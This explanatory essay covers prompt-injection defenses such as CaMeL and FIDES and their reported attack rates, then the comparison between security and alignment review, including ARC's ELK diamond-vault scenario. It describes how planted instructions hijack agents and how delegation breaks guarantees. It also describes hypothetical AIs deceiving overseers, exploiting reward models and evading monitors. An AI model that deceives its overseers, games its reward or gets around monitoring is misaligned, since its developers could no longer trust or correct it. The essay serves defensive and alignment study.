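In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". They assumed that untrusted text will sometimes fool a model, so they designed the system to limit what can happen when it does. This is close to defense by construction, because the protection comes from ordinary software around the model.

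CaMeL builds on a design with two language models that Willison proposed in 2023. A *privileged* model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A *quarantined* model processes the untrusted text but can't call tools. Instructions planted in that text may still change the quarantined model's output, but they can't add a step to the plan.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the budget and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the request into a short program before anything opens the notes:

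```python
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = quarantined_model("Which address is Bob's?", notes)
send_file("budget", to=address)
```

Willison's original design still lets an attacker alter the data a plan uses without changing the plan itself. If someone has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model might return the wrong address, and the program would send the budget to an attacker.

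CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. The software that runs the program tags `notes` as untrusted because other people can edit the file. It gives `address` the same tag because it was derived from `notes`. Before `send_file` runs, the software checks a policy, such as a rule that files may go only to addresses the user already trusts. If the address isn't trusted, the software asks the user for approval. Text in the notes cannot override this check, because the software applies fixed rules and does not interpret the text.

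Tags can also record who may read something. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes a related design, gives the example of Alex, whose inbox contains unpublished sales figures from Priya and a question about them from Marco. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco the second. If an agent writes a reply based on both, only people allowed to read both may see it:

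{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco on its own. Nobody in this example is an attacker, so the rule also prevents honest mistakes.

### What CaMeL costs

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted instructions, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and completed about as many tasks as an ordinary agent, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a greater loss of performance in a larger test, which ran CaMeL in systems where one agent divides the work among several others. The test used no policies like the rule about trusted addresses, so it covered only the separation between the plan and the untrusted text.

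On 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write a program to process information it has never seen, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and work out how to read it. The researchers had to add descriptions of every tool's output format before CaMeL performed reasonably well.

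They measured attacks on a different set of tasks, adapted from AgentDojo, with 949 attempts for each model and setup:

| Model | Success of attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

On these figures alone, CaMeL is well worth using with GPT-4.1 but not with GPT-5.5, which would complete fewer tasks and gain no measurable security. But the benchmark contains a limited range of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 may not resist stronger ones, since large adaptive tests have found successful attacks on every leading model. Google's Gemini 2.5 resisted old attacks much better than new ones, which is a reason to take this warning seriously. CaMeL's main advantage is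 that its protection doesn't depend on anyone having anticipated the attack.

### Where the guarantee ends

The few attacks that succeeded despite CaMeL all exploited delegation between agents. When one agent gives work to another, it may include text from an untrusted source in its request. The second agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it treats the untrusted text as instructions. The researchers proved that, under a mild assumption about what users may ask for, CaMeL's guarantee fails in any such system with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, even if each agent is secure by itself.

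Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, has agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, as the patched login form does with its database. It stopped every attack in the test. It lowered the completion rate on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. Like Lowe's attack on the Needham-Schroeder protocol, this break led to a corrected threat model, and the same researchers supplied the repair.

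Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to defend with CaMeL, because they normally look again after every step and CaMeL's planner must not see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in every situation it could foresee. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

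Policies for such agents are also difficult to write. A command to send an email always means the same thing, but a click might log in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. An attacker who misleads the model that reads the screen can't add steps to the plan but may influence which branch the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues tested extra checks against this and concluded that any such protection would be probabilistic.

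CaMeL can't help much with some requests, such as asking an agent to do whatever a colleague's email says, because the necessary steps are in untrusted text that the planner isn't allowed to read. An attacker may still be able to get a falsehood into a summary by planting it in the source document. CaMeL also does nothing about jailbreaks, because it treats the user as trusted.

Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. When a policy can't settle a case, the user has to decide, and people who get too many approval requests start to click "yes" without reading them. Willison, who called CaMeL the first defense against prompt injection to claim strong guarantees, was nervous about this part of it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, to verify an agent's behavior before the agent runs.

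### First uses in products

In May 2026 Microsoft added a related system, FIDES, to its toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels information in much the same way, but it lets the planner choose one action at a time, so the agent can adapt. Microsoft has also built experimental support for such labels into GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant. This support is off by default and does not yet cover every tool. The security company Sophos wrote in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that no version of CaMeL itself was ready for production use.

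Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges weaknesses in FIDES. Once an agent has read an untrusted text, the system treats everything the agent does as untrusted unless the programmer explicitly removes that text. This may lead to unnecessary requests for approval. A more serious weakness is that FIDES treats information from unlabeled tools as trusted and public, so an attacker who finds such a tool does not need to defeat the policy. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, which would be safer but would restrict agents until someone had labeled every tool.

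## What carries over to AI alignment

CaMeL limits the damage when a stranger's text misleads a model. AI *alignment* research is about making the model itself pursue the goals its developers intend. Much of this research concerns future systems more capable than people, so nobody can yet test a proposal on those systems. Some alignment researchers therefore judge a proposal much as cryptographers judge a cipher, by looking for a single case in which it fails. How much sense this makes depends on how closely alignment resembles security.

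### The diamond in the vault

The clearest example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera would show after each, and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a convincing fake, and the video would still look fine.

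The AI can predict that video correctly only if its calculations reflect the swap. ARC wanted a way to train a second part of the model, the *reporter*, to use this information when someone asks whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter ARC hoped for, the *direct translator*, turns what the AI has worked out into an answer. The one it feared, the *human simulator*, works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. If developers train the reporter only on scenes they fully understand, both kinds give the same answers during training, so the data can't determine which one results.

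ARC looked for a solution through *builder-breaker review*. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible situation in which it might fail. The builder says which reporter they hope to get in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad one that training could produce instead. The builder can reply that the situation is inconsistent, or that training would favor the good reporter after all. If the reply fails, the builder needs a new method. The first few rounds went like this:

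| Builder's method | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train on scenes that people can judge with confidence | The reporter learns to predict what people would believe |
| Have a person run the vault and try to fool other people, then train on that person's answers | The reporter checks for every trick a person could think of, but misses tricks based on physics that nobody understands |
| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding | Explaining what the vault's AI has learned may take far more computation than training it did |
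| Have people adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best | That model may contain nothing recognizable as a diamond |

To give a counterexample, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it had the information to answer correctly. The situation does not have to be likely. If it is possible, Christiano and colleagues write, the method "is not allowed to fail".

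They gave two reasons for being so demanding. A method that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterward, leaving too little time to develop another. Simple imaginary cases also let researchers go through many ideas without waiting for experiments. They still saw a place for practical work, and thought even some of the simplest approaches would probably play a role in a real attempt at alignment.

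In early 2022 ARC ran a public contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a method that could handle every counterexample published so far. A method could win even if ARC then broke it, as long as ARC needed a new counterexample to do so. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, with no single prize above $20,000.

One group of proposals relied on continuity and would penalize a reporter whose answers jump when the AI's internal state has barely changed. Suppose a thief puts up a screen showing a picture of the diamond, and tries this ten times, moving faster each time. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so the camera never records it moving. The human simulator would report a theft the first nine times and then say that all was well, while the direct translator's answers would hardly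 change. ARC's counterexample was an AI that represents the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes the list but reverses a sentence's meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would have to jump too.

ARC's contest had some of the virtues of NIST's. Its rules were public, and the same people both built and broke proposals. It also rewarded partial progress. But ARC acknowledged that its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice", whereas the attack on SIKE worked in practice.

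### Who the adversary is

It is not obvious that alignment researchers should think like security researchers. A cipher has to withstand people who want to read the messages, whereas in ARC's example nobody sets out to corrupt the reporter. The problem comes from a training process that rewards answers people believe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about alignment, argues that they should. He borrowed Schneier's term "security mindset" for the habit of asking how a system could fail. *Security mindset*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, lists one of his essays on it from November 2017. On this view, the danger comes from *optimization*, the search for whatever scores best, even if no enemy is behind the search. Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, has likewise pointed out that optimization finds extreme cases.

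Suppose that one in a million of the vault AI's possible plans would fool the camera, and that these plans produce better-looking videos than any other plan. An AI that chose a plan at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of fooling the camera. An AI that examined ten million plans and carried out the best-looking one would almost certainly fool the camera, because about ten of those plans would fool it. A test of a thousand random plans would probably not include any that fool the camera.

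In a biology experiment, Michael Wade repeatedly selected insect populations for having few adults. Some populations became more cannibalistic, while others matured more slowly or had fewer young. Restrained breeding might have met the same target, but selection produced, without any intention, changes that someone hoping for restraint would not have wanted.

Critics of the comparison with security reply that a training process doesn't adapt to defeat the people using it. If a filter stops 99 percent of new attacks, attackers study it until it stops almost none. If a training method gives an AI good values 99 percent of the time, no attacker is learning to get around it, so the method is close to a solution. They also point out that machine learning tolerates changes that would ruin a security system. Swapping two neighboring layers of a neural network often does little harm, but adding the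 salt to a password after hashing it instead of before makes the salt nearly useless.

Defenders of the security mindset answer that training tends to favor behavior that exploits any false assumption its designers make. Suppose developers reward an AI for writing good programs and penalize it for every vulnerability they find. If it writes a program with a vulnerability they can't detect, they give it full marks, and so unintentionally reward it for hiding flaws.

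Both sides accept that a badly misaligned AI, once it exists, would be an adversary, but the critics doubt that ordinary training is likely to produce one. The critics' 99 percent figure assumes that failures are independent of how people use the method. If the method fails mainly on tasks that people can't check, and those are the tasks people most want an AI for, the failure rate in use could be much higher than 1 percent.

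Evidence from actual training supports the defenders in cases where one model grades another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, notes that most alignment proposals use "helper" models to train or check a main model. A common helper is a *reward model*, which learns from people's ratings and then scores the main model's answers. Reward models have given high scores to gibberish, and developers have to add a penalty to keep the main model from drifting toward it. Training exposed these mistakes without anyone attacking the reward models.

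FAR.AI's researchers rated the risk that the main model would exploit the helper under several proposals. They rated it high when the helper supplies the reward, and low to medium when the main model only imitates people or when the helper only inspects the finished model. These ratings are subjective, but they are more useful than a general verdict on whether alignment is like security. A reward model needs testing by skilled attackers because training will search for its errors. Methods without such a search need less of this testing, at least until it is clear that someone or something will attack them.

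### Whether every input matters

Carlini, who had broken many image defenses, advised alignment researchers in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* to choose a problem that does not include adversarial examples as a special case, because "if it is, you're going to lose." Researchers had made only limited progress in defending models against slightly altered photographs, and a plan that requires a model to behave well on every possible input probably requires solving a harder problem.

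Carlini still saw value in worst-case tests. If someone who is trying to make a model deceive its user can't do it, the model is unlikely to do so by chance. This argument is good when the attackers are strong, but Carlini doubted that anyone knew how to test a language model reliably in this way. A failed attack may therefore reflect the attackers' limits more than the model's safety.

Many alignment proposals include adversarial examples, because their helper models have to judge whatever the main model produces. FAR.AI's researchers showed that even a highly skilled model can be vulnerable to such attacks. They trained a program to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, using less than 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's own training. The attacking program won 97 percent of games against a version of KataGo that plays better than any person. A later version of the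 attacking program won 76 percent of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, although about 2,000 are enough for KataGo to play far better than people.

But alignment may not require good behavior on every input. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of a self-driving car that earns 1 point for reaching its destination, loses 10 for crashing, and mistakenly earns 3 for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs. An attacker with the right stickers could waste the passenger's time but could not make crashing worthwhile. Reviewers would therefore consider this design broken if they counted any failure, but not if they counted only catastrophes.

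People aren't robust to every input either. Extreme pain or exhaustion could drive almost anyone to do something terrible, but most people try to avoid such situations. Critics of the security mindset suggest that an AI could also be safe enough if it avoided inputs that would corrupt it. This is a considerably lower standard than robustness to every input, though the AI would have to recognize the corrupting inputs in time.

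Partial protection is also less valuable when failures can shift to places it doesn't cover. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* compares AI systems to prisoners who do maintenance work. If guards start watching one office block, the prisoners do better work there but can dig their tunnel in the next block. Similarly, a tool that reveals some of a model's reasoning may make the model more useful without making it safe. A commenter on the post objects that the comparison assumes the adversary already exists, whereas a detector that works early enough could stop one from arising. Such a detector would need a very low failure rate but would not have to withstand a determined attack.

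FAR.AI's researchers preferred designs that tolerate some failures. They compared this to limiting a program's privileges so that a flaw does less damage. CaMeL is based on the same idea. One option is to check the main model with several helpers that work in different ways. If three independent helpers each miss a dangerous model 20 percent of the time, all three miss it only 0.8 percent of the time, but if they share the same weakness, that figure could be 20 percent. FAR.AI's researchers warned that a shared weakness is a real possibility, because adversarial examples made for one model often fool another.

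To refute a fault-tolerant design, a reviewer has to find a way for its helpers to fail together. The design already assumes that some helpers will fail, so showing that an attacker can fool one helper refutes only the claim that this helper is reliable.

### Breaks that nobody can run

Castryck and Decru published code that anyone could run to see it recover SIKE keys. ARC's breaker publishes a story about a hypothetical AI, which takes less work to produce than a working attack and is much harder to check.

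Security researchers answer this with a rude slogan, "POC or GTFO", which means that anyone who reports a flaw should supply a proof of concept or go away. *Security mindset* lists a March 2023 post by a writer called lc that recommends the same norm for alignment. The argument for it is that people easily invent attacks that sound convincing but don't work. Newcomers to security often find that their attacks "almost" succeed, because the engineers defending the system have already thought about such attacks. Warnings also carry little risk for whoever makes them, because people remember the ones that come true and forget the rest.

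A vague warning can even lead to the wrong repair. The Morris worm exploited a buffer overrun in a program called fingerd. Suppose someone who half understood such flaws had warned fingerd's programmer that an attacker might overwrite the program's instructions. The programmer could have made the instructions read-only and felt safe, but an attacker could still have overwritten the return address. A working exploit would have shown them both what they had to prevent.

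The PHP case also supports the norm, since the problem was suspected for two years without being fixed, and an exploit then led to a fix. But nobody should demonstrate the worst alignment failures, because a proof of concept for an AI that escapes human control would itself be the disaster. Demonstrations on small models are safer, but people can dispute their relevance. For example, researchers have trained models that appear to learn the intended goal and then pursue a different one in a new setting. In most of these experiments, more varied training data would have fixed the problem, and the models had no plan to behave well during training and then change. Both differences matter to someone worried about deliberate deception.

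A reasonable compromise is to give more credit to demonstrated failures and to ask people who have only an argument to say how unsure they are. ARC's rules partly did this. Christiano and colleagues allowed informal counterexamples only if the breaker could make them precise on request, as a mathematician can fill in the steps of a proof. This requirement rules out counterexamples that contradict themselves, but not consistent ones that describe things that will never happen.

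Cryptographers can run an attack on a cipher, whereas attacks on alignment schemes are imagined. This weakens the case both for rejecting an alignment scheme after a break and for trusting one that survives. A cipher that survives for years has withstood real computation by many people, while a surviving alignment scheme has withstood only the attacks a few people have imagined.

### How many tries, and who controls training

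Software companies can usually patch a flaw after someone reports it. In *Security Mindset*, elspood (2022) drew on more than twenty years of work in security to argue that alignment researchers may not be able to do the same.

elspood tested one organization's website every year and kept reporting the same flaw, which let an attacker insert code into a web page. Each year, the organization had added a filter for the previous year's attack and had not fixed the cause. The proper fix was to encode the text before displaying it, so that a browser would never run it. But elspood conceded that the industry had needed many examples of failed filters before it understood this. With powerful AI, the first real example "has a high chance of killing us", so researchers would have to learn from imaginary ones. If that is right, it favors demanding reviews and long lists of possible failures, even unlikely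 ones.

The estimate behind this argument is much less certain than the story about the website. Developers have observed many milder failures, including some that give models high marks for gibberish, and have had chances to correct them. It is unclear whether the serious failures will resemble the mild ones. ARC worries that a method might stop working soon after AI passes human ability, which is a reason to think that some will not.

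elspood also looked for ways to make it impossible for developers to introduce a class of flaw, as Rust does for most memory errors, and found practical ones for about 80 percent of the vulnerabilities in web applications. They usually worked by taking away a dangerous tool. elspood doubted that most AI researchers would accept such restrictions.

AI developers choose a model's training data and what to reward, a kind of control that security engineers rarely have over attackers. Developers can also inspect every weight, stop the training or go back to an earlier copy. FAR.AI suggested using earlier copies to deal with models that exploit their overseer. Developers would train the overseer on the exploits it has seen, then return the main model to an earlier copy and continue training it with the improved overseer. The overseer would no longer have to resist every trick the first time, as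 long as the same trick didn't keep working. If the model turned out differently after retraining, that would be a sign that it had been exploiting the old overseer.

Developers can also waste this advantage. A company that has spent heavily on a model is unlikely to abandon it after one failed check, and will probably adjust the training and try again. Suppose a check wrongly passes a dangerous model 5 percent of the time, and the company makes up to 20 attempts without fixing the underlying problem. If the results are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that the check eventually passes a dangerous model. FAR.AI therefore recommends keeping the results of some checks out of training. Reviewers can reasonably be less strict with a scheme that does this than with one that retrains a model until it passes.

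### How much to learn from a break

These differences affect how much we learn about a scheme when someone breaks it. Suppose researchers propose 1,000 schemes, of which 200 are useful because they would make real systems safer. Reviewers are clever and may use any situation they can imagine, so they break 90 percent of the useful schemes and 98 percent of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they fit a review in which almost every scheme fails.

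| | Broken | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful schemes | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Useless schemes | 784 | 16 | 800 |
| Share that is useful | 19% | 56% | 20% |

Before the review, a scheme has a 20 percent chance of being useful. If reviewers break it, that chance falls only to 19 percent, because they break useful schemes almost as often as useless ones. If it survives, the chance rises to 56 percent, because useful schemes are five times as likely to survive. A field that discarded every broken scheme would lose 90 percent of the useful ones.

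The numbers would be very different for a cipher, because a cipher that attackers can break in practice is not much use. If cryptographers broke 95 percent of bad ciphers and 1 percent of good ones, a break would lower the chance that a cipher was good from 20 percent to about 0.3 percent. Cryptographers can therefore drop a broken design with little risk of losing a good one. Alignment researchers who do the same when their breaks are less informative will drop good ideas.

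Reviewers could make their breaks more informative by counting only failures that someone has demonstrated or that are likely to arise. Suppose they then broke 90 percent of the useless schemes and 30 percent of the useful ones. A scheme's chance of being useful would fall to 8 percent if it was broken and rise to 64 percent if it survived. The number of useful schemes that survived would rise from 20 to 140. The number of useless ones that survived would also rise, from 16 to 80, which could be dangerous if anyone relied on them.

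Whether to keep a scheme also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so the same review can be too harsh for deciding what to study and too lenient for deciding what to deploy. If studying a useful scheme brings ten times as much benefit as studying a useless one wastes, a scheme is worth studying when its chance of being useful is above about 9 percent. By this standard, researchers should keep working on the broken schemes in the table. But if relying on a useless scheme does ten times as much harm as relying on a useful one does good, developers need to be more than about 91 percent sure that a scheme is useful before they deploy it. Even the schemes that survived are far below that threshold.

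A second review would help only if its reviewers caught flaws that the first group missed. If the second group's judgments on the 36 surviving schemes were independent of the first group's and equally harsh, it would pass about 2 useful schemes and 0.3 useless ones, and a scheme that survived both reviews would have an 86 percent chance of being useful. If the second group missed everything the first group had missed, all 36 would pass again and the chance would stay at 56 percent.

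*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers this problem for research done by AI. Developers might use AI agents to estimate the probability that the next generation of models is safe. The paper argues that the estimate could be disastrously wrong even if none of the agents were trying to sabotage it. Copies of the same model share weights and training data, and the studies they produce share methods and assumptions, so a hundred studies could look like overwhelming evidence even if they all relied on one false assumption. The paper adds that human researchers also share biases.

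### Evidence from 2026

Research suggests that even experts have trouble judging proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The study first had to measure how often the researchers agreed with one another. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6.

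At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues 53 percent of the time, while chance would give 50 percent. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Overall agreement did not improve, at 49 percent, but it reached 68 percent for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues built their test from 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimated that experts agreed 77 percent of the time on these easier cases.

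The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60 percent of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Some models' estimates changed by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Developers therefore had little reason in August 2026 to let a model choose between safety proposals by itself.

The 77 percent figure measures agreement, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research. People may also agree more easily on counterexamples than on the experiment plans these researchers scored. Still, if experienced people disagree about half the time on which plan is better, one reviewer's rejection of an alignment scheme is weak evidence, and a scheme needs several reviewers who judge it independently.

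Progress is easier to judge when a failure can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that public benchmarks already cover, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They had AI agents devise and test training methods to reduce each one. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents found methods that improved the results for all ten without making the models less capable.

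For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent. If a model started at 60 out of 100, for example, the agents would have raised its score to 94 and the human researchers to 68. The agents refined their methods through repeated testing, which may explain part of the difference.

Repeated testing against known benchmarks also made several image defenses look better than they were. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by trying the best methods on benchmarks that the agents had not used, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods still worked. This is good evidence that the improvements extend beyond the original tests, and obtaining it did not require settling an argument about a hypothetical AI. But none of these checks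 was an attack designed for a particular method by someone who had studied it. Tramèr and colleagues used attacks of that kind to break all thirteen of the image defenses they chose.
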